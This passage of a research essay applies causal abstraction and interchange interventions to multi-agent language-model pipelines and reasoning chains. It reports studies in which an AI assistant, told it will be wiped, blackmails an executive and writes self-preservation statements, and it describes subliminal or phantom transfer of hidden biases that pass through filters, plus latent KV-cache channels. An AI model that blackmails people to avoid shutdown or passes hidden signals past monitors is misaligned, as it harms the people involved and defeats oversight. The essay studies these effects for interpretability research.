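Attribution patching and distributed alignment search both have to trace how a small change in the swapped value affects the final outcome. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Ottawa" 0.30. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, here 0.62, and picks "Canberra" if the number is below the probability of "Canberra". Raising that probability to 0.71 or lowering it to 0.63 doesn't change the word, but lowering it to 0.62 switches the word to "Ottawa". The gradient is zero on either side of the switch and undefined at the switch. Attribution patching would therefore estimate that nothing before the sampler had any effect, and distributed alignment search would have no information about how to adjust its rotation.

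A database lookup causes the same problem. Small changes in the passages' scores leave the same three passages at the top until another passage overtakes one of them, and top-k routing inside a mixture-of-experts model has similar jumps. A tool call usually runs an ordinary program that returns a result such as "tests passed", with no gradient. Many developers also use models through services that return only text, so they can't compute gradients even within one model call. An experimenter with access to the weights can still use both methods inside a single call, up to the point where the model picks a word.

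The average outcome over many runs changes smoothly with a model's word probabilities, and reinforcement learning relies on this. But estimating the gradient of that average takes many runs, so attribution patching loses most of its savings in computation.

Text poses another problem for distributed alignment search because it has no coordinates to rotate. For example, no message lies halfway between "Canberra" and "Ottawa". Some multi-agent systems exchange vectors instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) audits such systems, partly by measuring how far a changed message shifts the receiver's behaviour. In these systems, an experimenter with access to the receiver's weights could in principle learn a rotation of the message itself.

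### What the substitutes cost

The simplest substitute for gradients is to try every swap. In a pipeline of 10 steps, each a single model call, testing 20 possible replacements for each step's output with 50 reruns per replacement takes 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 runs. If the experimenter reuses the recorded steps before the swap, a swap at step k needs 10 − k new calls. These add up to 45 across the 10 steps, so the total for one input is 45 × 20 × 50 = 45,000 model calls. In a deterministic network with 10 components and 20 alternative inputs, attribution patching would estimate all 200 swaps from 21 forward passes and one backward pass.

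| Experiment on one input | Runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited reruns | 50 | 500 |
| Every single swap | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Every pair of swaps at two different steps | 900,000 | 4,800,000 |
| Three model-written replacements per step, with two judge calls per run | 1,500 | 9,780 |

Even 50 reruns give only a rough estimate. If about half the runs succeed, the standard error of the success rate is 7 percentage points.

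The last row of the table shows the saving when a language model proposes a few promising replacements. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find which kinds of error in an agent's run lead to others. A language model rewrites a faulty step to remove one error, and the agent then redoes its later reasoning with all tool results held at their original values. One model judge checks that the error is gone, and another checks whether a later error remains. Only runs with a successful repair count towards the estimate.

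Holding the tool results fixed reduces the resources the experiment needs, but it hides any effect that passes through a tool. For example, if the repaired step changes the search query, the agent still reads the results of the old query. Hou and colleagues used the resulting map of errors to help models diagnose failed runs. On one part of TRAIL, a benchmark of annotated agent failures, the map raised GPT-oss-120B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 25.8 to 37.2. The map also contained links based only on correlations, so this gain is weak evidence that the links found through interventions are correct.

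The judges also serve as part of the alignment map, because they turn long passages of text into high-level values such as "error present". Any classifier can do this, but its mistakes affect the score. If the high-level model were always right and the classifier misread 5% of the outputs, the measured interchange intervention accuracy would be about 95%. Judges may also disagree. When Yoon and Kim compared two judges' scores for the router, the judges gave the same yes-or-no verdict in 80% of cases, but their agreement on severity was only 0.128, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

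### Searching for the abstraction itself

All these substitutes test a high-level model that someone has already proposed. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, learn one from measurements of the low-level system. They assume that a few hidden factors carry all the influence between the low-level variables, and that each factor has some low-level causes and effects that no other factor shares. Training needs gradients only of the model they fit, not of the system under study. To use the method on a pipeline, an experimenter would first have to turn messages into numbers. It is also unclear whether a few factors could summarize an agent that rereads its whole history at every step. So far, they have tested the method on simulations with known answers and a network that does arithmetic.

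Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, still learn a subspace but don't require a complete high-level model. The investigator lists the possible answers and writes a rule for how a swap should change the network's answer. In a multiple-choice task, for example, a swap should carry over the position of the chosen option. If the other run favours its fourth option and the current question labels its options X, C, P and A, the answer should become "A". The network's own probabilities show which option it favours, so the method needs no answer key. On a standard benchmark, the method performed about as well as training on prepared pairs of questions. It needs activations, answer probabilities and gradients through the frozen network, so only the list of answers and the rule would carry over to a text pipeline.

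In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a high-level model with an imperfect score and look for the inputs on which it works. They make swaps between pairs of inputs in both directions and link two inputs if both swaps succeed. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to recognize its members. In one test, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C". One location in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 0.78. In most of the inputs on which it worked, "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. Repeating the procedure revealed the missing intermediate steps.

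Li and colleagues find the location to swap either with distributed alignment search, which needs gradients, or by swapping whole activation vectors, which needs only read and write access to them. The sorting step uses only the results of swaps, so it can work on a pipeline. In the capital-cities example, it might separate questions on which the reader follows the document from those it answers from memory. One hundred questions give 9,900 ordered pairs, so at 50 reruns per pair the experiment would take 495,000 calls to the reader.

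## When can a natural-language message count as one causal variable?

Suppose a company uses two language models to handle invoices. One, the checker, compares each invoice with the order and writes a message to the other, the payer, which pays or holds the invoice. The simplest high-level model of this system has one variable between the invoice and the payment, with the values "approved" and "rejected". Its alignment map must assign the value "approved" to "The invoice is approved", "Fine by me, go ahead and pay" and many other strings. This is a value merge that groups messages by meaning.

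When people say that the payer sent the money because the checker approved the invoice, they treat the checker's message as one causal variable. This is sound only if intervention and abstraction still commute, which leads to three conditions. First, all approving strings must have the same effect downstream, because overwriting the message with any of them translates into setting the high-level variable to "approved", and the high-level model makes one prediction for that value. Second, the value must be readable from the message alone in every context where the message occurs, because the translation uses nothing else. Third, the verdict must reach the payer through the message, not through another source that usually agrees with it, because the high-level model has only one path from the verdict to the payment.

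### One value with several effects

A payer that chooses its actions partly at random has no single response to a string, so the comparison is between probabilities. If M is the message, Y is the payer's action, and s and s′ are two strings with the same value, then the merge requires

P(Y | do(M = s)) = P(Y | do(M = s′))

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Their version is stricter than the equation above because the two strings must lead to the same high-level result for every setting of the noise. If two wordings each led to payment in 70% of runs, but on different random draws, they would satisfy the equation and violate the stricter version. The difference matters for questions about what one particular run would have produced.

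Now suppose that the message "The invoice is approved" leads to payment with probability 0.9, and "I see no reason not to approve this invoice" leads to payment with probability 0.5. A rejection leads to payment with probability 0.1. The effect of approval then depends on how often the checker uses each wording.

| Share of approvals in the plain wording (illustrative numbers) | Probability of payment after approval | Increase over rejection |
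|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the company replaces the checker with a model that hedges more, the share of plain approvals might fall from 80% to 20%. The effect of approval would then drop from 0.72 to 0.48, even though the payer is unchanged.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous if the value it sets does not determine the underlying causes. In their cholesterol example, which uses invented numbers, total cholesterol is "medium" when one of HDL and LDL is high and the other is low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HDL is high and 0.8 if LDL is high, so setting total cholesterol to medium could result in either probability.

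A randomized trial would produce a single estimate, and nothing in the data would show that the estimate depended on which drug the doctors had used to change the total. Similarly, an experimenter who randomly assigned approvals and rejections but wrote every approval as "The invoice is approved" would find an increase of 0.80, and more runs would only make that number more precise. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the range of possible effects, here 0.40 to 0.80, to average over them with stated prior probabilities, or to answer "can't tell".

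An ambiguous intervention can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium cholesterol give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. But another disease depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Its probability therefore depends on how the doctors set the total. Similarly, two approving messages might lead to payment equally often, while only the hedged one makes the payer add a note for the auditor. Merging the two messages into one value would be sound in a high-level model that ends with the payment, but not in one that includes the note.

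Two wordings of a message are unlikely to have exactly the same effect when the reader is a language model. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a variable has a definite effect only if its different underlying causes give the same probabilities, a coincidence that a standard assumption of causal inference rules out. A short program that searches for the word "approved" produces such coincidences by design. A language model computes its response from the whole string, so any change of wording can shift the probabilities slightly.

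These shifts can add up. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) placed an irrelevant story before a question and varied the phrasing of each sentence. Choosing among phrasings that kept the meaning could reverse a model's usual answer. They also tested other cues, including typos and irrelevant lists. Averaged over all the cues tested in models answering without a reasoning step, the gap in log-odds between the most extreme prompts was about 10 times the standard deviation among random prompts. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an answer.

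For example, suppose the payer pays with probability 0.70 on average, and random rewording changes the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.3. One standard deviation either way covers probabilities from 0.63 to 0.76. A range 10 times as wide as the standard deviation, with the same centre, covers 0.34 to 0.91. Treating the wordings as equivalent might therefore be a fair approximation for messages a checker writes in the ordinary way, but a poor one for messages someone has selected for their effect.

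### Messages that depend on their context

The message "Yes, go ahead" approves an invoice if the payer has just asked whether to pay it, but puts the invoice on hold if the payer has just asked whether to hold it. No function of the string alone can return both values, so the alignment map is not well defined. The earlier example of one page that lists every country's capital has the same problem.

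Swapping messages between runs then gives misleading results. Suppose the experimenter records "Yes, go ahead" in a run where it meant "pay" and writes it into a run where the payer has asked whether to hold the invoice. The payer holds the invoice, but the high-level model predicted a payment, so the experimenter counts a mismatch even though the payer interpreted the message correctly.

One remedy is to merge the question and the answer into a single variable, but the experimenter must then swap both together and cannot study the answer alone. Another is to require messages that make sense by themselves, such as "Invoice 4417 is approved". But if the experimenter swaps this message into a run about invoice 4418, it refers to the wrong invoice, and the payer may reasonably ignore it. The experimenter could change the number, but the payer would then read a string that the checker never wrote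 in any run. The message "Approved" avoids both problems as long as only one invoice is under discussion, because the same message then refers to the invoice in the new run.

### Other routes for the same information

The checker may record its verdict in a database as well as in its message, and the payer may read both. The two always agree in ordinary runs, so an experimenter has to make them disagree to find out which one affects payment. The table gives invented probabilities of payment for the four combinations of message verdict and database verdict.

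| | Database says "approved" | Database says "rejected" |
|---|---|---|
| Message approves | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Message rejects | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Approval raises the probability of payment by 0.80 if both the database and the message change, by 0.65 if only the database changes, and by 0.15 if only the message changes. A high-level model that treats the verdict and the message as one variable would fit every ordinary run but would badly mispredict the effect of editing the message.

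The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presents an extreme case in which two variables in a causal model always have the same value, but only one affects the output. If the definition of abstraction covers only inputs on which the two variables agree, a high-level model can count as a valid abstraction even if it attributes the output to the variable that has no effect. That model makes a wrong prediction as soon as the two variables differ. A commenter replied that such a model is acceptable if it explicitly states the condition that the variables are equal. The author agreed that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the model a good explanation of the mechanism.

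Knowledge that both models share is harder to remove than a database entry. Suppose both have learned in training that companies usually pay small invoices without a review. The payer may then pay every small invoice whatever the checker writes, but the message will seem to cause the payment because the checker approves most of these invoices too. The shared knowledge isn't stored in a text that can be edited, so an experimenter can change only the message and the invoice. If changing the message from approval to rejection leaves the payments unchanged, the high-level causal model needs a direct arrow from the invoice to the payment.

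Some systems also have a channel that people can't read. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, describe agents that send a short visible message together with their full KV cache, the internal numbers a language model computes and stores as it reads and writes. The receiving model can use these caches to combine evidence from several agents. Overwriting the visible message leaves the original cache in place, so the experimenter changes only part of what the receiver gets.

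If information about the verdict travels by several routes, such as the message and the database entry, one can still define a single variable for the verdict by merging them. The merged variable's effect in the table is 0.80. To measure this effect, an experimenter has to change both sources at once, so the result no longer supports the claim that the message caused the payment.

### Changing one feature of a text

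Social scientists face a related problem when they use text as the treatment in an experiment. To learn whether voters favour candidates with military service, a researcher might show one group a biography with a sentence about it and another group the same biography without that sentence. But the sentence may also suggest the candidate's age, sex or political views. The experiment measures the effect of adding the sentence, which is the effect of military service only if these other impressions don't affect voters' opinions. To separate the effects, researchers can use many texts in which the features vary separately, but only for features they have thought of.

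The features of a checker's message are similarly connected. If we change only the first word of "Approved: the amounts match the order", we get "Rejected: the amounts match the order". This message contradicts itself, and the payer may ignore it or ask for clarification. If we also change the reason, the message makes sense, but a different payment could then be due to either change.

Beckers and Halpern describe a formal counterpart of this problem. If high-level variables are not logically independent, some combinations of their values make no sense, and neither do the interventions that would produce them. In one of their examples, changing an object's mass changes its kinetic and potential energy together, and they obtain a useful abstraction by not allowing interventions on the mass. For the invoices, this would mean allowing only edits that change the verdict and the reason together,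 and treating the pair as one variable.

The experimenter has to choose the permitted edits in advance to avoid the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues describe. A written rule might allow any message of at most 20 words that gives a verdict and a matching reason and does not mention urgency. The experimenter can then send the payer several messages that fit the rule and see whether "verdict with reason" has a definite effect.

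### Information that the plain meaning leaves out

Wording can also carry information that nobody would count as part of a message's meaning. The best evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, a "student" copy of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

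Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether ordinary sentences can pass a preference from one model to another when their meaning is fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. As a control, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a model given no instruction about animals.

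The copy with the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than the control. The difference was 11 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Sentences that insulted the animal had about the same effect, with differences of 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles. Merging messages by meaning would give the two sets of paraphrases the same values, but they had different effects on the models trained on them.

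This finding concerns training, and a payer that only reads a message does not train on it. The finding becomes relevant if the company later fine-tunes the payer on old messages. The merge might then predict today's payments well but not the payer's behavior after its next update. Gisler and colleagues also used the same model as teacher and student, did not have people check the paraphrases, and tested only preferences for animals.

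Later experiments found similar effects in other kinds of text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a teacher to count letters and then collected its answers to general instructions. Training on these answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, when the student started as the same model as the teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A control student scored 26.6%. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that preferences for animals passed to students in all eight new tasks it tried, but unevenly. In a summarizing task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

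Whether text has such an effect also depends on which model reads it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the internal direction associated with a trait helped a model predict trait-laden text most reliably when that model had written the text. The training method may matter too. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarizes a study that found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. That study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), notes that OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues used.

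The evidence for transfer between different models is stronger when the text is natural language that leaves the writer some freedom. Draganov and colleagues reported "phantom transfer" in 2026. In their setup, a biased teacher model writes concise answers to questions, and a filter removes every explicit reference to the bias. The remaining answers still passed biases between model families such as Gemma and GPT, and none of the tested defences reliably detected them.

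Jürß and Liò showed that at least part of this content is ordinary meaning spread thinly over many texts. They represented the content of each answer as a vector, subtracted the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to this average. When they had an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison, this method identified the topic of the bias with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without it, the correlation was 0.46. For a bias towards the United Kingdom, the closest terms for GPT-4.1 included "telly" and "bloke", while those for a Gemma model included "Antiques" and "Vintage".

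The signal belongs to the dataset as a whole rather than to any single answer, so no finer reading of one message is guaranteed to find it. A high-level model could represent the signal as a property of the writer that slightly affects all its messages, and still use each message's plain meaning as its value.

Even the effect on a trained student can be easy to miss. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that many students, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the name of their own model family, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. An experimenter who asked only the one-word question would have concluded that the wording made no difference to the student.

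There is less evidence about hidden content in messages that models only read. *Thought Virus* reports that a bias in one agent spread, in weakened form, through a network of six agents. This is evidence of hidden content only if the plain meaning of the messages stayed the same. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's experiments control the meaning more tightly, and some of the phrasings that shifted one model's answers shifted other models' answers in the same direction. But the researchers chose the phrasings, so the results don't show that models send each other such signals in normal use.

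### Finer values, tolerances and fixed wordings

A defender of the merge can reply that "approved" was too coarse and split it into "plainly approved" and "approved with a hedge", which have definite effects of 0.9 and 0.5. With "rejected", that makes three values, and the number of ordered pairs to test rises from 2 to 6. With 10 values it would be 90. If every string had its own value, the condition would hold automatically, but the high-level model would predict nothing about untested messages.

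The experimenter also needs a rule for assigning strings to the finer values. Sorting the strings by their observed effects makes the equation true by construction for the strings in the sample, so the sorting is informative only if it also predicts the effects of new strings. Even then, it describes only one payer. A different payer might ignore hedging and respond to politeness instead, so the company would have to revise the values whenever it changed the model.

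The alternative is to keep the coarse value and accept some error. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a measure of distance between the predicted and actual results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. They note that an earlier definition uses the largest distance instead of the average. For messages, the two can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose 95% of approvals use the plain wording and the rest use the hedged one. The high-level model predicts payment with probability 0.88, the correct average for this mix. This prediction is off by 0.02 for the plain wording and 0.38 for the hedged one, so the largest error is 0.38 but the average is only 0.038.

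This model passes a tolerance of 0.05 on the average error but fails the same tolerance on the largest error. The average is appropriate as long as the same checker keeps writing the messages. If a new checker hedges half the time, the average error of the old prediction rises to 0.20. Someone who wants to manipulate the payer can also choose the rare wording every time, and then only the largest error matters.

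Xia and Bareinboim keep the coarse value without any error in the predicted probabilities by defining "setting it" as a random choice among the detailed values it covers, with the same frequencies as in the unmodified system. In their example, two insurance companies sell the same two cheap plans. The chance that an insurer approves a claim is 0.9 under one plan and 0.1 under the other. The better plan makes up 80% of the first company's cheap-plan sales and 20% of the second's. "Choose a cheap plan" therefore gives a 0.74 chance of approval at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every question the high-level model can express, including counterfactual ones.

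But the company now affects the claim even when the type of plan is fixed, so the high-level model needs an arrow from the company to the claim. The same would happen with the invoices if the checker hedged more about large ones. If it used plain wording in 95% of approvals of small invoices and 20% of approvals of large ones, setting the verdict to "approved" would give a payment probability of 0.88 for small invoices and 0.58 for large ones. The high-level model would then need an arrow from invoice size to payment, even if the payer never sees the invoice. This arrow would not represent a separate channel, because size affects payment only through the checker's choice of words.

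Developers can also change the system so that the coarse value becomes accurate. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that agents may have to communicate in a formal or semi-formal language if nobody finds a way to detect or remove hidden cues. In the invoice system, a short program could replace the checker's message with either "APPROVED" or "REJECTED". All approvals would then affect the payer in the same way, because the payer would always read the same string. But this also removes information the payer may need. If the checker hedged because an invoice looked suspicious, the lower payment rate of 0.5 was a useful response to that doubt, and the new format would prevent it.

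## What happens when a message or reasoning step is changed?

The result depends partly on what replaces the original text. Suppose the checker writes "I see no reason not to approve this invoice" and the payer pays. To test whether the message caused the payment, an experimenter can choose among five common replacements, each of which measures something different.

| Replacement | Example | What a comparison with the original measures |
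|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The payer sees only the invoice | The effect of receiving this message at all |
| Placebo | "Invoice 4417 belongs to the March batch" | The effect of the content, beyond the presence of a message |
| Message from another run | "Rejected", from a run on a different invoice | The effect of whatever differs between the two messages |
| Handwritten text | "Do not pay this one" | The effect of a chosen meaning, in words the checker might never use |
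| Resampled text | A new message from the checker about the same invoice | The effect of a message the checker could have written here |

Deleting a message or replacing it with a placebo tests only whether the message matters. To learn how its meaning affects the payer, the experimenter has to compare messages that differ in meaning but have the same form, sender and position.

With resampling, the experimenter can't choose a message's meaning directly, so they have to draw many messages and keep the ones with the meaning they want to test. If the checker rejects this invoice in 1% of draws, getting one rejection takes 100 draws on average.

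### Edits the model would not have written

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each sentence can influence the next, much like messages between components. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning of such models in a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research. In this scenario, an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive will wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. In some runs, the assistant threatens to reveal the affair.

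The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent the threat, such as doubts or ethical concerns, and let the model continue. The sentences came from four sources: the researchers themselves, other models, the same model's reasoning in other runs, and resampling. For resampling, they drew many next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. They call the resampled sentences on-policy because the model could plausibly have written them there. They call the other three kinds off-policy.

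Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The same pattern appeared in a whistleblowing scenario and at randomly chosen positions in the text.

The difference was smaller in the text right around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11% of resampled sentences and 24% to 28% of the others. It changed its plan after 67% of resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of the others.

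Part of the advantage may come from the content of the resampled sentences. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", would fit almost anywhere. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came right after the model had generated a scenario in which someone stole a passcode, so it cast doubt on that particular scenario. The experiment therefore varies how specific the doubt is as well as whether the model generated the text.

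The advantage also depends on the task. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32% of resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

These results are a warning for causal abstraction, because an interchange intervention on text would normally insert a sentence from another run of the same model. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored these sentences most often (28%). A low interchange intervention accuracy could therefore mean that the high-level model is wrong, or only that the swapped text didn't fit its new context. One possible remedy is to take only the high-level value from the other run, for example "doubts the plan", and express it with a sentence the model itself produces in the current run. The alignment map allows this if it gives both sentences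 the same value.

### When a removed step comes back

If an experimenter deletes a sentence, the model may write the same idea again two sentences later. The deletion will then seem to have no effect even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling repeatedly. They remove the sentence, let the model continue, and find the sentence in the continuation closest in meaning to the removed one. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample from that point. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds until the idea stops reappearing.

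They then compare the outcomes of runs in which the idea never returned with those of runs that kept the sentence:

importance = D_KL[ p(outcome without the idea) ‖ p(outcome with the sentence) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same. If there are two possible outcomes and the probability of one changes from 50% to 46%, the divergence is about 0.003.

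Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail scored higher. A simpler measure, which ignored whether the idea came back, had given all types of sentence roughly similar scores. Part of the planning sentences' higher score may come from how the method selects runs, because a run with no mention of a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat.

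This procedure is a soft intervention on many later steps, so it is closer to write-protecting a shared record than to editing it once.

A sentence can also predict the outcome while barely influencing it. When the model Qwen3-8B assessed job applications, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. That sentence had a tiny causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

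Other influences build up over many sentences. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted the first part of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Some increase was inevitable because each full chain led to that answer. But the gradual rise suggests that no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence, so swapping one sentence at a time would have missed most of it.

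### Reasoning models often repair the damage

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made much cruder edits. They took 600 mathematics problems that nine models could all solve, cut each model's reasoning at one of five points, and applied one of seven edits. Some edits were harmless, such as a correct next step by another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The model then continued from the edited text eight times.

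In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. After a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to that problem. Results were similar for science and logic problems.

The same tendency makes off-policy edits weak in the blackmail scenario. A model that notices it didn't write a sentence and discards it will give its usual answer, even if a sentence of its own would have changed that answer. The original question also remains in the prompt, so the model can work out the answer again. An unchanged answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

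Paraphrasing all the reasoning so far was the most consistently harmful edit, even though the paraphrase was meant to preserve the content. von Recum and colleagues link this harm to a drop in expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unedited reasoning, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. The harm is a problem for any alignment map that assigns the same value to texts with the same content. But the paraphrase replaced everything up to the cut, while the other edits changed only the last step, so the amount of foreign text may also have mattered.

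An experiment with the word "Wait" gives some evidence that doubt plays a role. On logic problems, adding the word after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised the share of problems with mostly correct answers by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points after an early paraphrase.

Recovery also took more reasoning. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. But Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least 331% more after every kind of edit, even a correct next step, so restarting it in the middle of its reasoning may have been enough to cause the increase. A self-swap, which restarts the model from its own unedited text, would separate the effect of the restart from that of the edit.

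In another test, one model continued another's edited reasoning. Success depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had written it. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, succeeded on 97% to 99% of problems whichever model had written the earlier text, while the weakest succeeded on 65% to 68%.

### Hiding a message or replacing it with a placebo

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) ran a similar experiment on messages between agents. In each task, an executor agent has to carry out office work, such as a payment, under a policy with a prerequisite, such as an approval. It chooses one of three actions: check the prerequisite and then act, act directly, or do nothing. A program then carries out the chosen action in two simulated worlds that differ only in whether the prerequisite holds. Acting directly is harmless if the prerequisite holds but violates the policy if it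 doesn't. Fixed rules, rather than a model judge, determine whether there was a violation.

In the main experiment, two specialist agents and a coordinator worked on the task first, and the coordinator wrote a recommendation to the executor. Zhu generated this earlier work once and kept it fixed. The executor then received the real message, no message, or an uninformative placebo in the same format. Everything else stayed the same, so differences between the three conditions come from the message or from the executor's randomness. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super, with 48 tasks and five repetitions per model, for a total of 960 matched comparisons.

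| Message to the executor | Violations | Task completed when the prerequisite held |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Hidden | 1.0% | 55.9% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |

The real message raised violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message and by 16.4 points compared with the placebo. In teams of two, the violation rate was 31.7% with the real message, 0.9% with no message and 4.7% with the placebo. But the executor could also avoid violations by doing nothing, and without the message it often failed to complete safe tasks.

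In these tasks, the executor could find a safe action by itself. Zhu also built 12 tasks in which only the message told the executor how to look up the prerequisite. The executor completed these tasks safely in 88.7% of runs with the real message, 22.1% with a placebo and 14.6% with the message hidden. With a message that gave the wrong lookup route, it did so in only 1 of 240 runs. These results confirm that the method can detect a message the executor needs, but they don't show how often real agents need one, because the tasks were built so that the message would help.

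These comparisons show that the messages and their content matter. A follow-up experiment tests more directly how the executor interpreted the messages. Zhu sorted 959 of the frozen recommendations by the action they advised and compared each with neutral text of the same length.

| Coordinator's advice | Cases | Violations with the real message | Violations with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the prerequisite first | 713 | 0 | 39 |
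| Act directly | 219 | 218 | 21 |

Advice to check first lowered violations by about 5 percentage points, while advice to act directly raised them by 90 points. "A message arrived" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, like setting total cholesterol, because its effect depends on what the message advises. If these two effects held and fewer than about 6% of messages advised direct action, delivering the messages would reduce violations on average.

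This also explains much of the difference between the four models. Sonnet 5 never advised direct action in 240 cases, and its messages did not increase violations. Qwen3 Next advised it in 78 of 240 cases, and its messages raised violations by 31.7 points. Since each model read its own messages, this doesn't show that Qwen3 Next is more likely to follow the advice it reads.

Zhu didn't assign the two kinds of advice at random, so tasks that led to direct advice may have differed in other ways. But Zhu compared each case with a version of itself, so the effect within each row of the table is causal. In a smaller test, Zhu also supplied the recommendations directly. Safe recommendations lowered the risk and risky ones raised it.

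Changing only the sender's label had almost no effect on the violation rate, which went from 22.7% to 22.2%. The executor chose a different action in 60 of the 959 cases, but this may be mostly noise, because the action also varied in 14 of 192 cases in a separate check that ran the same prompt three times.

Counting only the violations an intervention prevents can also overstate its benefit. In the follow-up, hiding the message prevented 209 of the 218 original violations but caused 31 new ones, because some executors no longer received the advice to check first. All of these tasks are synthetic and end after one action, and Zhu designed the follow-up tests after seeing earlier results.

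### Separating content from sender

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* separately varies a message's content and its apparent sender. Two agents play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, they can exchange a short, non-binding message before choosing action A or B. Across four games and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

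This comparison changes every message and everything that follows from it. To isolate the latest message, the researchers replayed recorded games up to each choice, replaced only the current message, and read the model's probabilities for A and B. If p is the probability of A in one round and q the probability in the next, the expected rate of switching is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. Because the formula uses the probabilities directly, the result doesn't depend on which action the model samples.

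The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. The unrelated text begins "The sky is blue. Grass is green."

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Reader's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the reader's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
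| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

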